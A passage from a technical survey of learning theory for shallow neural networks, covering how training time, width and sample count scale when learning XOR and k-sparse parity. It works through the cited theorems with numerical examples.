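If the test error is the mean squared error, only the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01 test whether the network finds both directions. The target has variance 1, so a constant prediction already reaches the loosest threshold. Learning only the x₁ part would leave an error of 0.2. With the squared loss, the label-weighted covariance matrix of this target has eigenvalues in the ratio 2 to 1, so κ = 2, as in the calculations above.

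A falling exponent is weak evidence for the theorem's formula. If the network needed exactly 20d examples, the exponent would be 1 + log 20/log d, which falls from 1.65 at d = 100 to 1.43 at d = 1,000. The exponent would also fall if the network needed on the order of d·log d examples. The search did not go below 1.1, so it could not have found an exponent of 1. The results do suggest that this network needs far fewer than d² examples.

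The experiment also used a different algorithm from the theorem's. The network was trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, in batches of 32 for up to 1,000 passes over the data, from a standard initialization. There was no first stage of T steps, so the results can't be used to find the best T. At d = 10,000, the theorem's bound with its constant set to 1 corresponds to an exponent of 1.75 at the best T, close to the top of the range searched in the experiment.

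### Matching the step size and starting length to T

T cannot be changed on its own. In the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, each step multiplies the strong signal part by η. After T steps its length, relative to the starting length of the neuron, is about ηᵀ/√d. The second layer can fit a nonlinear function only if the trained neurons have a useful length, neither too short for the activation to bend nor so long that w·x leaves the range that the biases cover. This requires ηᵀ ≈ √d, or

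η ≈ d^(1/(2T)).

At d = 10,000, η is therefore about 100 for one step, 10 for two, 4.6 for three and 3.2 for four. With η = 10, two steps bring the strong signal part to about 1, but a third would bring it to 10. The weight decay has to be 1/η, so it also changes with T.

The exact formula divides d by a factor of order (log d)² before taking the root, then divides the root by a constant. These divisions keep |w·x| at most 1 on every second-stage example. The new biases are uniform between −3 and 3, and the proof needs w·x to stay in the smaller range from −1 to 1 to build polynomials out of shifted copies of the activation.

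Zhang and colleagues also report that power iteration fails if the step size is too small. A small step with ordinary weight decay leaves most of the old random vector in place, so the signal again grows slowly.

The starting length has to be extremely small. The two approximations behind power iteration, σ′(w·x) ≈ w·x and a network output of zero, get worse as the weights grow. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the matrix by a constant times m·d³ times the length of the longest neuron. During the first T − 1 steps the neurons can lengthen by a factor of up to √d, which turns d³ into d^3.5. The error also compounds, by a factor of up to 5/4 per step. The theorem therefore requires a starting length of at most

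(4/5)ᵀ / (constant · m·√n·d^3.5).

With d = 10,000, m = 100, n = 10⁷ and T = 2, the proof allows a starting scale of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, before the constant. The last step of the first stage undoes this tiny scale by dividing the gradient by the starting length. A more careful proof could probably allow larger weights, since this one bounds the error for every example by its worst case. The paper's experiment used ordinary starting weights and still found both directions.

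ReLU networks are less sensitive, because scaling a neuron up or down does not change when it switches on. For Glasgow's proof, a starting length of 1/(log d)^C is small enough.

### Predicting when a network takes off

The logarithmic step counts assume that the second-layer weights are not close to zero relative to the first layer. Many networks start with a second layer at or near zero, and both layers then have to grow together. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) propose a simple model of this case in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*. A shallow MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a fully connected network with two layers, and an ODE (ordinary differential equation) describes how a quantity changes continuously in time.

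Their model replaces the individual neurons with two kinds of variable. One is a scale s for each relevant input coordinate, which measures how strongly the first layer responds to it. The other is an output coefficient v for each term of the target. Every s starts at 1/√d and every v at zero. While the network's output is still far from the target, the equations for two simple targets are

- linear target x₁: s grows at rate c·v, and v grows at rate c·s,
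- quadratic target x₁² − 1: s grows at rate 2c·s·v, and v grows at rate c·s².

The constant c depends on the activation and is smaller for input coordinates with a smaller variance.

In the linear case, s and v speed up each other's growth, so both grow exponentially. Learning takes a time of about (1/c)·log(2√d/√c), which grows with log d. In the quadratic case, v starts at zero and grows at a rate of only c/d, and s hardly moves until v is about as large. This wait is of order √d/c, and the total time is about 1.1·√d/c. For a product x₁x₂, the factor is 1.6 instead of 1.1. With c = 1, increasing d from 100 to 10,000 lengthens the linear time from 3 to 5.3 and the quadratic time from 11 to 111.

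This is consistent with the logarithmic time for XOR. If v started at 1 and stayed there, s would grow at rate 2c·s, and the quadratic target would also take time proportional to log d. Zhang and colleagues fix the second-layer weights at +1 or −1 during the first stage. Glasgow starts both layers at the same size, and with ReLU the relative growth rate depends on the ratio of the two sizes, not on how small they are. So the number of steps can depend heavily on how the second layer starts.

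Turnbull and colleagues compared the predicted times with actual training runs. They trained networks with 8,192 neurons by online SGD on 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs, with fresh batches of 4,000 examples, a step size of 0.01 and up to 100,000 steps. The input coordinates had different variances, falling roughly as a power of the coordinate's index, so that different targets had different values of c. The activation was a shifted SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

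For linear targets, the predicted and measured learning times agreed closely across the coordinates tested. For quadratic targets, the agreement was good but slightly worse for coordinates with a large variance. The networks also learned the square of one coordinate about √2 times faster than the product of two, as the equations predict. The experiments did not include cubic or higher targets because the predicted training times were too long.

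These experiments confirm how the learning time depends on c and on the type of target, but they do not test how it depends on d. All the comparisons of learning times used d = 100, and the other experiments used two or three dimensions. The prediction that quadratic targets take a time proportional to √d comes from the simplified equations and has not yet been tested by varying d in a trained network.

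The model predicted training less accurately for the target (x₁² − 1) + (x₂² − 1), which has two equally strong directions. About 500 of the roughly 8,000 neurons in the network grew far faster than the rest, and the loss fell earlier than predicted. Turnbull and colleagues think these neurons caused the early drop. The model cannot reproduce this because it tracks only one average scale per coordinate, not individual neurons. In a real network, some neurons start closer to a signal direction than others, and when growth is self-reinforcing, their lead increases.

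For staircase targets such as x₁ + x₁x₂, the loss falls in two stages, first when the network learns x₁ and then when it learns the product. The model roughly predicted when both drops would occur, but only when the variances of the two coordinates differed by a factor of about 1,000. Its predictions became less accurate with larger variances and smaller step sizes.

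## A complete run on sparse parity

The algorithm of Kou and colleagues for k-sparse parity takes a number of steps proportional to log d, like small-step training on XOR. Small-step training separates signal from noise by growing the signal weights, whereas this algorithm keeps them at their starting size and shrinks the noise weights at every step until they are negligible.

### The training rule

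The network is f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)ᵏ + … + aₘ(wₘ·x)ᵏ. Every weight in both layers starts at +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and the second-layer weights then stay fixed. Each step uses B fresh examples to compute g, the average push on a first-layer weight w under the correlation loss, and then makes the update

w ← (1 − λη)·w + η·S(g).

Here S(g) is the sign of g, or 0 if g lies in the dead zone between −ρ and ρ. The threshold ρ is 0.1·k! and the weight decay λ is 1.

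Taking the sign of the gradient keeps all neurons learning at the same pace. For k ≥ 3, ordinary gradient steps would make neurons with slightly larger signal weights learn faster than the others, because the gradient multiplies k−1 of those weights together. Kou and colleagues also cite earlier findings that sign SGD behaves much like Adam when the steps are small.

### Good and bad neurons

When the weights start at ±1, the population push acts only on the signal weights, and its direction depends on the neuron's initial signs. A neuron is good if its second-layer weight a equals the product of the signs of its k signal weights, and bad if a equals minus that product. For k = 2 and a = 1, a neuron with signal weights (1, 1) is good and one with (1, −1) is bad.

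With λ = 1, the population updates, which a large enough batch reproduces exactly with high probability, are simple:

- A signal weight of a good neuron gets a push in its own direction. Its size becomes (1 − η)·1 + η = 1, so it never changes.
- A noise weight gets no push in either kind of neuron. Its size after t steps is (1 − η)ᵗ.
- A signal weight of a bad neuron gets a push against its own direction, so its size s becomes (1 − η)s − η. Once s is below 0.1^(1/(k−1)), the push lies in the dead zone and the weight only decays.

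The good neurons are exactly what a parity network needs. Take one neuron for each of the 2ᵏ sign patterns on the signal coordinates, with a equal to the product of the signs and no noise weights. Kou and colleagues show that y·f(x) then equals k!·2ᵏ for every input. For k = 2 the network is

(x₁+x₂)² + (−x₁−x₂)² − (x₁−x₂)² − (−x₁+x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

A bad neuron with the same sign pattern as a good one has the opposite second-layer weight, so the two cancel at the start. The network can therefore learn the parity only if the bad neurons lose their signal weights.

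### A run with d = 1,000, k = 2 and η = 0.1

Every neuron starts with a signal part of length √2 and a noise part of length √998, which is 22 times as long. The population updates then give:

| Step | Size of a noise weight | Length of the noise part | Signal part, good neuron | Signal part, bad neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31.6 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 11.0 | 1.41 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 3.8 | 1.41 | 0.020 |
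| 30 | 0.042 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.16 | 1.41 | 0.00086 |
| 207 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.41 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In good neurons, the noise part becomes shorter than the signal part at step 30. In bad neurons it never does, because the signal weights collapse within six steps and then shrink at the same rate as the noise.

The number of steps to the crossing is about log(d/k)/(2η), so it rises only from 30 at d = 1,000 to 63 at d = 1,000,000. The growth is logarithmic because of the weight decay. Without decay, the noise would keep its length and each step would add a fixed η to the signal weights of good neurons. The crossing would take 214 steps at d = 1,000 and about 7,060 at d = 1,000,000.

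The theorem's guarantee needs (k+1)·log(d)/η steps, which is about 207 here. The proof requires every noise weight to be at most d^(−(k+1)), or 10⁻⁹, so that the noise part of w·x is negligible for all neurons at once. This bound is much stricter than the task seems to need. At step 50, the noise part of w·x has a standard deviation of 0.16, while the signal part in a good neuron is 0 or ±2.

The step size of 0.1 is slightly larger than the proof allows. To stop a bad neuron's signal weights from overshooting zero, the proof requires η/(1 − η) < 0.1^(1/(k−1)), which means η < 1/11 for k = 2. In this run the weights still go from 0.18 to 0.063 without overshooting.

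Other step sizes show why the run uses many steps. With η = 1/2, the first step sets the signal weights of a bad neuron to exactly zero, the noise halves at every step, and the crossing comes after five steps. With η = 1, the first step replaces each weight with S(g), which removes the noise completely but also reverses the signal weights of the bad neurons. If k is odd, the reversal turns them into good neurons, and one step is enough. If k is even, they stay bad, with their signal weights at full size, and continue to cancel the good neurons.

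So the first batch already identifies the signal coordinates, and the later steps only remove noise weights and bad neurons. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves a similar result for identification alone. With a single neuron that has equal weights and a suitable bias, one round of sufficiently precise gradient measurements is enough to identify any k-sparse parity.

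### The theorem

Theorem 4.3 of Kou and colleagues covers every k up to order √d. Let δ be the allowed probability of a failed run, ε the allowed error rate and C a large unspecified constant. The conditions are:

- width m ≥ C·5ᵏ·log(1/δ), which gives every sign pattern a similar number of good neurons,
- dimension d ≥ C·log²(2m/ε),
- batch size B ≥ C·2ᵏ/((k−1)!)² · d^(k−1) · log^(k−1)(16mdBT/δ) · log²(8mdT/δ),
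- step size η ≤ 1/C, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1·k!.

After T steps, where T is of order k·log(d)/η, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained network satisfies y·f(x) ≥ 0.25·k!·m on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. This lower bound is half the value that the ideal network would reach with m/2 good neurons spread evenly over the sign patterns.

The error rate ε appears only in the condition on d, so halving ε requires only a slightly larger d and no more examples. Glasgow's theorem for XOR also relates the error to the dimension, but it requires d to grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

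For the run above, with δ = 0.01 and C set to 1, the conditions give a width of 115 and a batch of about 96 million. A direct estimate of the batch size needed is far lower. In the first step, the sampling error of one coordinate of g has a standard deviation of 2‖w‖/√B, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With four million examples this is 0.03, compared with a threshold of 0.2. If the errors are close to Gaussian, all 115,000 noise coordinates stay in the dead zone with a probability above 99.99%.

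The first step is the hardest because ‖w‖ only shrinks afterwards, and the error shrinks with it. The theorem keeps B constant, so the whole run uses 207 times as many samples as the first step. If the batch shrank in proportion to ‖w‖², the run would use only about six times as many.

Kou and colleagues extend the result to training both layers at once, but the second layer barely changes. Its step size must be below about 0.00045 in this example, which limits the total change in each second-layer weight to 0.093 over the run.

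### The experiments

Kou and colleagues trained small networks with this rule on three parities and averaged the test accuracy over 10 runs:

| k | d | Width | Batch size | η | ρ | Epochs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 64 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25 | 99.69% ± 0.29% |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 256 | 0.05 | 1 | 50 | 97.75% ± 1.37% |
| 4 | 20 | 128 | 2,048 | 0.02 | 3 | 100 | 96.89% ± 0.44% |

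They also plotted the weights of one good and one bad neuron for each k. In the good neurons the signal weights stayed roughly constant and the noise weights decreased. In the bad neurons all the weights generally shrank.

These problems are small. With d = 8 there are only 256 possible inputs, and if an epoch is one step, training drew 1,600 examples from them. Each value of k was tested at only one value of d, so the experiments cannot show how the number of steps or the batch size needed grows with d.

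The batches were also too small for the dead zone to work as it does in the proof. The following estimates are for the first step:

| k | Push on a signal weight | Threshold ρ | Standard deviation of the sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 24 | 3 | 29 |

The typical error is larger than the threshold in every row, so most noise weights received a random update of size η. For k = 4 it is also larger than the push on the signal weights. The networks probably learned anyway because the updates to a noise weight change sign from step to step and partly cancel, while the push on a signal weight is biased in the same direction at every step. The high accuracies suggest that the algorithm tolerates much more sampling error than the proof allows, but they do not test the proof's claim that noise weights receive no updates.

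### What the result depends on

The most serious restriction is the dependence on the coordinate basis. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that SGD is rotation-equivariant, meaning that if the problem and the starting weights rotate together, the training path rotates with them. Sign descent and Adam do not have this property, because they process each coordinate separately. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which sign descent converges to the same decision boundary when the data rotate by any angle up to 45 degrees, while the boundary of plain gradient descent rotates with the data.

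For parity, a rotation can stop learning. Suppose d = 10,000, k = 2, and a rotation spreads each signal direction evenly over all coordinates. The push on a typical weight is then about 0.03, far inside the dead zone of 0.2, so every weight decays toward zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would let much of the signal through, but the batch would have to be 100 times as large to keep the sampling error below the threshold. In general, the required batch would grow like d², while Glasgow's plain SGD would still need only about d examples.

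The activation and the threshold both have to match k, and a wrong guess can be fatal. On XOR, with every other part of the rule adjusted to the guess:

- With z³, the population push is zero on every weight, so the whole network decays.
- With z⁴, the threshold is 2.4 and the push on a noise weight has size 24. In a good neuron this push points in the weight's own direction, so the noise weights stay at ±1 forever.

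With z⁴, the push on a signal weight is about 12,000 at d = 1,000, so a threshold of 1,000 would restore the separation at the start. But choosing such a threshold requires knowing that k is 2.

The correlation loss is also unusual in having no minimum, since a larger correct output always lowers it. Only the weight decay limits the weights, and the signal weights of good neurons settle at 1/λ, so λ = 1 keeps weights that start at ±1 exactly where they are. Other losses would make the neurons interact, and the exact calculation above would no longer hold.

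### Cost compared with other methods

For general k, Kou and colleagues compare their theorem with the earlier theorem of Barak and colleagues and a result from Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), both for ReLU networks trained on the hinge loss. The 2023 paper, *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, starts each neuron with s weights at 1 and the rest at 0. The table omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

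| | Width | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | 2^Θ(k) | d^(k+1) | d |
| Edelman and colleagues | (d/s)ᵏ | (s/k)^(k−1)·d² | constant |
| Kou and colleagues | 2^Θ(k) | d^(k−1) | log d |

For d = 1,000 and k = 4, the example counts in the first and last rows are 10¹⁵ and 10⁹. With a small s, the method of Edelman and colleagues needs only about a million examples, up to a constant, but a width of the order of 10¹². Their theorem and that of Barak and colleagues cover only even k, while sign SGD also handles odd k.

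The batch condition of Kou and colleagues requires about 10¹⁷ examples per step, not 10⁹, at d = 1,000 and k = 4, when the logarithms are included and δ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and C = 1.

Kou and colleagues describe their result as matching a lower bound for statistical query methods, which use the data only through approximate averages. Edelman and colleagues state such a bound for gradient descent. If the number of parameters times the number of steps times the batch size is well below dᵏ, training fails with high probability to learn at least one k-sparse parity. The bound assumes that an adversary can choose the gradient errors, as long as they are no larger than typical sampling error. Sign SGD uses about d parameters, log d steps and d^(k−1) examples per step, so the product is dᵏ up to logarithmic factors.

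The bound does not apply to methods that use individual examples in other ways. Shoshani and Shamir point out that, without label noise, learning a parity means solving a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination can do with about d examples. For d = 1,000 and k = 4, that is about a thousand examples, compared with at least a billion for sign SGD. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites the sign SGD result as tight, but also cites a conjecture that the optimal number of examples is of order d^(k/2), which is smaller than d^(k−1) for every k above 2.

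The number of examples needed also depends on whether they are independent. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies inputs that follow a random walk, so that each one is close to the one before, with a loss that compares consecutive inputs. In this setting, a two-layer ReLU network with about d neurons learns any k-sparse parity with fixed k in about d steps on batches of about d examples. The total is about d² examples, times a constant that depends on k. At d = 1,000 and k = 5, that is a million examples times the constant, compared with 10¹² for sign SGD on independent inputs before constants and logarithms.

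## How wide the network must be

Proofs and experiments on sparse parity use very different widths because extra neurons help in several ways, each requiring a different number of neurons. The network needs enough neurons to cover the sign patterns that make up the parity, and enough to express the final function once training has found the signal directions. Extra neurons also raise the chance that one starts in an unusually good position, which can reduce the number of training examples needed.

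### Covering every sign pattern

In the sign SGD algorithm of Kou and colleagues, a good neuron keeps its starting signs on the k signal coordinates throughout training, while the weights of bad neurons shrink toward zero. The network must therefore contain the right sign patterns from the start. There are 2ᵏ patterns, each with two possible second-layer weights, so random initialization divides the neurons into 2ᵏ⁺¹ groups. These groups also need similar sizes, because the second layer stays fixed and the contributions of the patterns partly cancel.

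With m neurons, the expected size of a group is μ = m/2ᵏ⁺¹. The Chernoff bound, a concentration bound for counts of independent events, limits how far the actual size N strays from μ:

P(|N − μ| ≥ αμ) ≤ 2·exp(−α²μ/3).

A union bound multiplies the right-hand side by the number of groups. Setting the result equal to the allowed failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m = 3·2ᵏ⁺¹·log(2ᵏ⁺²/δ) / α².

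For k = 3 and δ = 0.01 this is 387/α². The tolerance α depends on how the patterns cancel. Take an input x and write out y·f(x) for the activation t³. Each good neuron whose signs equal those of x on the signal coordinates, or are exactly opposite, adds 27. Every other good neuron subtracts 1. If all groups are within a fraction α of their expected size, then

y·f(x) ≥ 54·(1 − α)·μ − 6·(1 + α)·μ = (48 − 60α)·μ.

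Keeping half of the ideal value of 48μ, as the theorem guarantees, requires α = 0.4 and a width of about 2,400. Getting only the sign right requires α below 0.8 and a width of about 600.

The theorem requires a width of at least a constant times 5ᵏ·log(1/δ). The number of patterns accounts for a factor of 2ᵏ. The rest is needed because the cancellation becomes more delicate as k grows, so the groups have to be more even. The same calculation gives a tolerance of 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.3 for k = 4.

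Counting the patterns directly shows that much smaller networks can work. With the activation tᵏ, a good neuron with signs b computes the same function as one with signs −b. For k = 3 there are therefore four different functions, and a random neuron has a 1/8 chance of being a good neuron that computes any given one. The chance that at least one function is missing is at most 4·(7/8)ᵐ, which is 0.7% for m = 48, the width Kou and colleagues used. If all four are present, the network almost always gets every sign right, because one matching neuron outweighs 26 others.

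None of these counts depends on the input dimension d, because only the signs on the k signal coordinates matter. The noise coordinates affect the batch size and the number of steps, both of which depend only logarithmically on the width.

For ReLU networks, Barak and colleagues prove a similar result with a width of order 2ᵏ·k·log(k/ε), where ε is the target error. Roughly one neuron in 2ᵏ has suitable starting signs, and the network needs such neurons with about k different biases. For k = 4 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 380, ignoring the constant factor.

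### Expressing the parity

A network needs very few neurons if its first-layer weights already pick out the signal coordinates. In their one-step proof, Barak and colleagues use a zigzag function of the sum of the k signs. This function passes through k + 1 points, so it has k straight pieces. A network can represent it with k ReLU neurons and a constant added to the output, because one neuron supplies the first slope and each of the others supplies one bend. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* gives a similar construction with k + 1 tanh neurons. A single neuron is enough if its activation is a zigzag or a sine wave.

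Barak and colleagues also trained networks with only k neurons. These networks learned the parity in a reasonable share of runs, but only with batches of at least 16 examples, and some runs got stuck before reaching a correct solution. Networks with 10 neurons or more learned it even with one example per batch.

Expressing the function therefore takes a number of neurons proportional to k, while covering the sign patterns takes a number exponential in k. If k is fixed, both numbers stay constant as d grows.

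### Why fixed features need a width that grows with d

This independence from d is possible only because the first-layer weights move. Theorem 5 of Barak and colleagues shows what happens if they do not. Suppose a method computes F fixed features of the input, scaled so that the feature vector has length at most 1, and then fits a linear function of them with a weight vector of length at most R. If

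F·R² < ε²·C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of possible sets of k coordinates, then there is at least one k-sparse parity on which the method's average hinge loss exceeds 1 − ε. A predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.

This is because different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of one bounded feature with all C(d, k) parities add up to at most 1. Over all F features, the total is at most F, so there is some parity whose squared correlations with the features add up to at most F/C(d, k). The correlation of any allowed predictor with that parity is at most R·√(F/C(d, k)), which is below ε.

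With d = 1,000, R = 10 and a target loss of 0.5, the condition requires about 415,000 features for k = 3 and about 100 million for k = 4. In the kernel regime, the number of features is the number of parameters, about m·d, so for fixed R the width m has to grow like dᵏ⁻¹. A larger R permits fewer features but requires the method to amplify very weak correlations.

This limit does not apply to a trainable neuron, because its gradient, computed on a large enough batch, identifies the signal coordinates among all d coordinates at once.

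### Lucky neurons and the limits of extra width

The neurons' initial overlaps with the signal are roughly Gaussian, so a wider network is more likely to contain a neuron with several times the typical overlap. Such a neuron takes fewer steps to learn the signal.

The growth law for XOR shows how much time this saves. The table uses d = 10,000 and a step size of 0.1. For the best neuron, it uses the overlap that a fraction 1/m of neurons exceed.

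| Width m | Best starting overlap, in units of 1/√d | Steps until its signal matches its noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 87 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 77 |

Widening the network from 10 neurons to a million shortens training by only 28 steps, because the best overlap among m neurons grows like √(2·log m) and the number of steps depends only on the logarithm of that overlap. By contrast, a random search in which each neuron tried its own guess would finish about 100 times sooner with 100 times as many neurons.

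Barak and colleagues tested this on a 3-sparse parity in 40 dimensions. They trained networks ranging in width from 1 neuron to 3 million, with batches of 128 and a step size of 0.1, and ran each setting 1,000 times. Networks of width 1 and 2 cannot represent the parity, so they counted these as successful at 55% accuracy. The widest network had about 300 neurons for each of the 9,880 possible sets of three coordinates, yet the number of steps needed to learn the parity still levelled off as the width grew. The main benefit of extra width was that very slow runs became rarer, because a network with many neurons is likely to start with at least one that is well placed. The pattern was the same in 30 and 50 dimensions.

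Barak and colleagues also found that none of a million repeated runs solved the problem almost immediately, as some would have if training were a random search. When they repeated training from the same starting weights with different examples, the runs took similar times, so how long a run takes depends mostly on its starting weights. Networks with the activation tᵏ were a partial exception, since their error fell faster as the width and batch size increased.

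### Buying examples with width

These experiments used fresh examples at every step. Width becomes much more useful when examples are scarce. The lower bound of Edelman and colleagues applies to the product of parameters, steps and examples per step, which stays the same if the number of examples halves and the number of parameters doubles. For at least one parity, the chance that training learns anything about the target is at most proportional to this product. The bound does not show that a real network can make up for fewer examples with more parameters.

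Edelman and colleagues use a sparse start, in which each neuron begins with only s nonzero weights, though all its weights can move during training. A neuron is lucky if its s coordinates include all k signal coordinates, which happens with probability about (s/d)ᵏ. Whether a lucky neuron is on depends on the majority of s coordinates instead of all d, so the signal in its gradient is much stronger.

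When d = 1,001 and k = 4, a neuron with all its weights equal to 1 receives a push of about 0.000013 on each signal weight. A lucky neuron with s = 101 receives about 0.0004, or 32 times as much. The number of examples needed to detect a push is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting the lucky neuron's push takes about 1,000 times fewer examples. But only about one neuron in 10,000 is lucky.

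In general, reducing s by a factor of 10 reduces the number of examples needed for detection by a factor of 10ᵏ⁻¹ but increases the required width by a factor of 10ᵏ, so the width always grows by a larger factor than the number of examples shrinks. The number of examples in the full theorem also contains a factor of d². Edelman and colleagues say that setting small gradient entries to zero would remove this factor.

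They also analyse starts with s smaller than k, where a neuron that happens to begin with some of the signal coordinates has to find only the remaining ones. When k and s are both even, a width of order (d/k)ˢ and about (d/k)ᵏ⁻ˢ⁻¹ examples are enough to produce a good set of neurons in one step. For d = 1,000, k = 4 and s = 2, that is 62,500 neurons and 250 examples, ignoring constant factors. The theorem shows only that a small part of the network then approximates the parity, not that further training makes the whole network use that part.

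Edelman and colleagues tested the tradeoff in about 200,000 training runs on parities with k = 3 and 4 in 50 to 300 dimensions. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 and the dataset size from 100 to a million examples, and ran each setting 50 times. A run counted as a success if the test error was at most 10% after 100,000 steps.

Wide networks succeeded on datasets far smaller than dᵏ, where narrow networks failed. Greater width never reduced the success rate by more than chance variation, although a wider network can memorise more. The benefits of width also appeared with ordinary dense starting weights. Starting each neuron with two nonzero weights worked best and let networks succeed on smaller datasets, but Edelman and colleagues do not fully understand why two was the best number. Some settings succeeded, failed with more data, and succeeded again with still more.

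In a smaller experiment, Edelman and colleagues tested whether the lucky neurons were responsible for the learning. They trained a network of 100 neurons, each starting with two nonzero weights, on a 5-sparse parity in 50 dimensions. They then kept the five neurons with the largest final weights, reset them to their starting values and trained them alone. This small network learned quickly, while most five-neuron networks with new random starting weights did not. On 16 real tabular datasets with numerical columns, greater width and sparse starting weights also tended to improve accuracy, especially when training data were scarce.

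### Width, precision and time

Two neurons with the same weights give no more information than one, so the number of neurons can overstate what a network can detect. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* instead measures effective width, the smallest number of functions whose weighted sums approximate every neuron's output to a given accuracy. For example, a thousand identical neurons have an effective width of 1.

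The paper considers training rules that leave the first layer unchanged when every gradient measurement is zero. If each measurement can be wrong by up to τ, the effective width at the start has to be at least of order dᵏ⁻²·τ² to learn every k-sparse parity. A version that ignores the signs of the weights gives the stronger bound dᵏ⁻¹·τ², and a matching construction shows that this is the right order up to logarithms. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, so substituting 1/n for τ² gives a simple trade-off:

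effective width × number of examples ≈ dᵏ⁻¹.

If the number of examples n is about dᵏ⁻¹, the required width does not depend on d, which agrees with the results of Barak and colleagues and of Kou and colleagues. With fewer examples, the network must be wider.

The matching construction needs fewer neurons than the one by Edelman and colleagues. Each neuron has equal weights on a pool of s coordinates and zero weights elsewhere. If a pool contains all but one of the k signal coordinates, the average gradient is zero everywhere except on the missing coordinate, where it has the full strength of order s^(−(k−1)/2). The network therefore needs only enough pools that every set of k − 1 coordinates lies in at least one of them, which takes about (d/s)ᵏ⁻¹·log d neurons instead of (d/s)ᵏ.

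For d = 1,000, k = 3 and s = 100, there are 499,500 pairs of coordinates, and each pool covers 4,950 of them. By a union bound, about 1,300 random pools can cover every pair. The number of examples is of order s² = 10,000, compared with d² = 1,000,000 for a single neuron that reads all the coordinates. The pools therefore need 100 times fewer examples but 1,300 times as many neurons, which is a slightly unfavourable exchange because of the logarithm in the union bound.

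This construction identifies the signal coordinates from one round of measurements, but it is not ordinary training. To connect it to SGD, the paper assumes that precision accumulates over steps as if the weights were fixed. The network should then need an effective width, summed over all training steps, of about dᵏ⁻¹ to learn the parity.

Experiments on 3-sparse parities in 5 to 11 dimensions roughly agreed, with the summed effective width at the time of learning approximately proportional to d². The range of dimensions is narrow, and in 11 dimensions there are only 2,048 possible inputs. The method also gives only an upper bound on the effective width.

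In 10 dimensions, the time to fit the training data was roughly inversely proportional to the effective width. The time to reach good test accuracy followed the same pattern up to a certain width, then rose. One possible explanation in the paper is that a very wide network can fit the training data through its second layer alone, leaving too little error to drive learning in the first layer.

### Choosing a width

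For parity with the activation tᵏ, starting weights of ±1 and a second layer fitted after the first, every distinct pattern needs at least one good neuron. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ distinct patterns, and each neuron has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of supplying any given one. With failure probability δ, this gives a minimum width of

m ≥ 2ᵏ·log(2ᵏ⁻¹/δ).

For δ = 0.01, the network needs at least 22 neurons when k = 2, 48 when k = 3 and 107 when k = 4. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises the minimum for k = 3 by only 37 neurons. The Chernoff formula is the safer choice if the second layer stays fixed and the result must be proved. ReLU networks need about k times as many neurons because they also need a range of biases.

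The number of examples then determines whether this minimum is enough. If n is well above dᵏ⁻¹, a few times the minimum protects against slow runs, and further width saves little time. If n is smaller, the pool construction suggests a width of about

m ≈ (k − 1)·log d · dᵏ⁻¹/n,

with each neuron starting on a pool of roughly n^(1/(k−1)) coordinates. For d = 1,000 and k = 3, a budget of 10,000 examples gives about 1,400 neurons, and a budget of 1,000 gives about 14,000. These are estimates of scale, since the proofs leave the constants open. Sparse starts also help only if the signal directions line up with the input coordinates.

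## From separated weights to accurate predictions

The network's predictions can still be useless after the signal part of the weights becomes longer than the noise part and the neurons respond to the right directions. In most of these procedures, the second-layer weights are still random signs, so the sum of the neurons is only weakly related to the label. Sign SGD on parity is an exception because its good neurons already add up to the parity.

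Once the weights have separated, either layer-wise or joint training can produce an accurate network. Layer-wise training freezes the first layer and fits the second, while joint training keeps updating both. Braun and Imaizumi note that most theoretical work uses layer-wise training, although joint training is the normal practice.

### Fitting the second layer on frozen features

After the last first-layer step, Zhang and colleagues freeze the first-layer weights, draw a new bias for every neuron uniformly between −3 and 3, and train only the second-layer weights on n new examples with weight decay. The output is linear in the second-layer weights and the loss is convex in the output, so the training problem is convex and gradient descent reaches its minimum. The new examples are independent of the first layer, so the standard error bounds for linear models apply.

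The new biases give the network its nonlinear shapes. Suppose the first layer has learned a single direction u, and write z = u·x. Without biases, ReLU neurons along ±u can produce only σ(z) and σ(−z), so every combination of them is two straight lines meeting at zero. With biases, the bends can sit anywhere. For any smooth function h and any z between −1 and 1,

h(z) = h(−1) + h′(−1)·(z + 1) + ∫ h″(t)·σ(z − t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

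A neuron with bias −t should therefore get a second-layer weight proportional to h″(t). For h(z) = z², these weights are all equal. The constant and linear terms come from neurons with biases between 1 and 3, which are active for every z in the range. This is one reason to draw biases from a wider interval than the inputs cover.

*Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) uses almost the same procedure. The first layer is trained for one step with all biases at zero, then the biases are set to random values and frozen, and the second layer is trained by SGD on fresh batches. According to the paper, the first phase could also use random biases with more technical work, so the zero biases make the first gradient easy to compute but aren't essential to the method.

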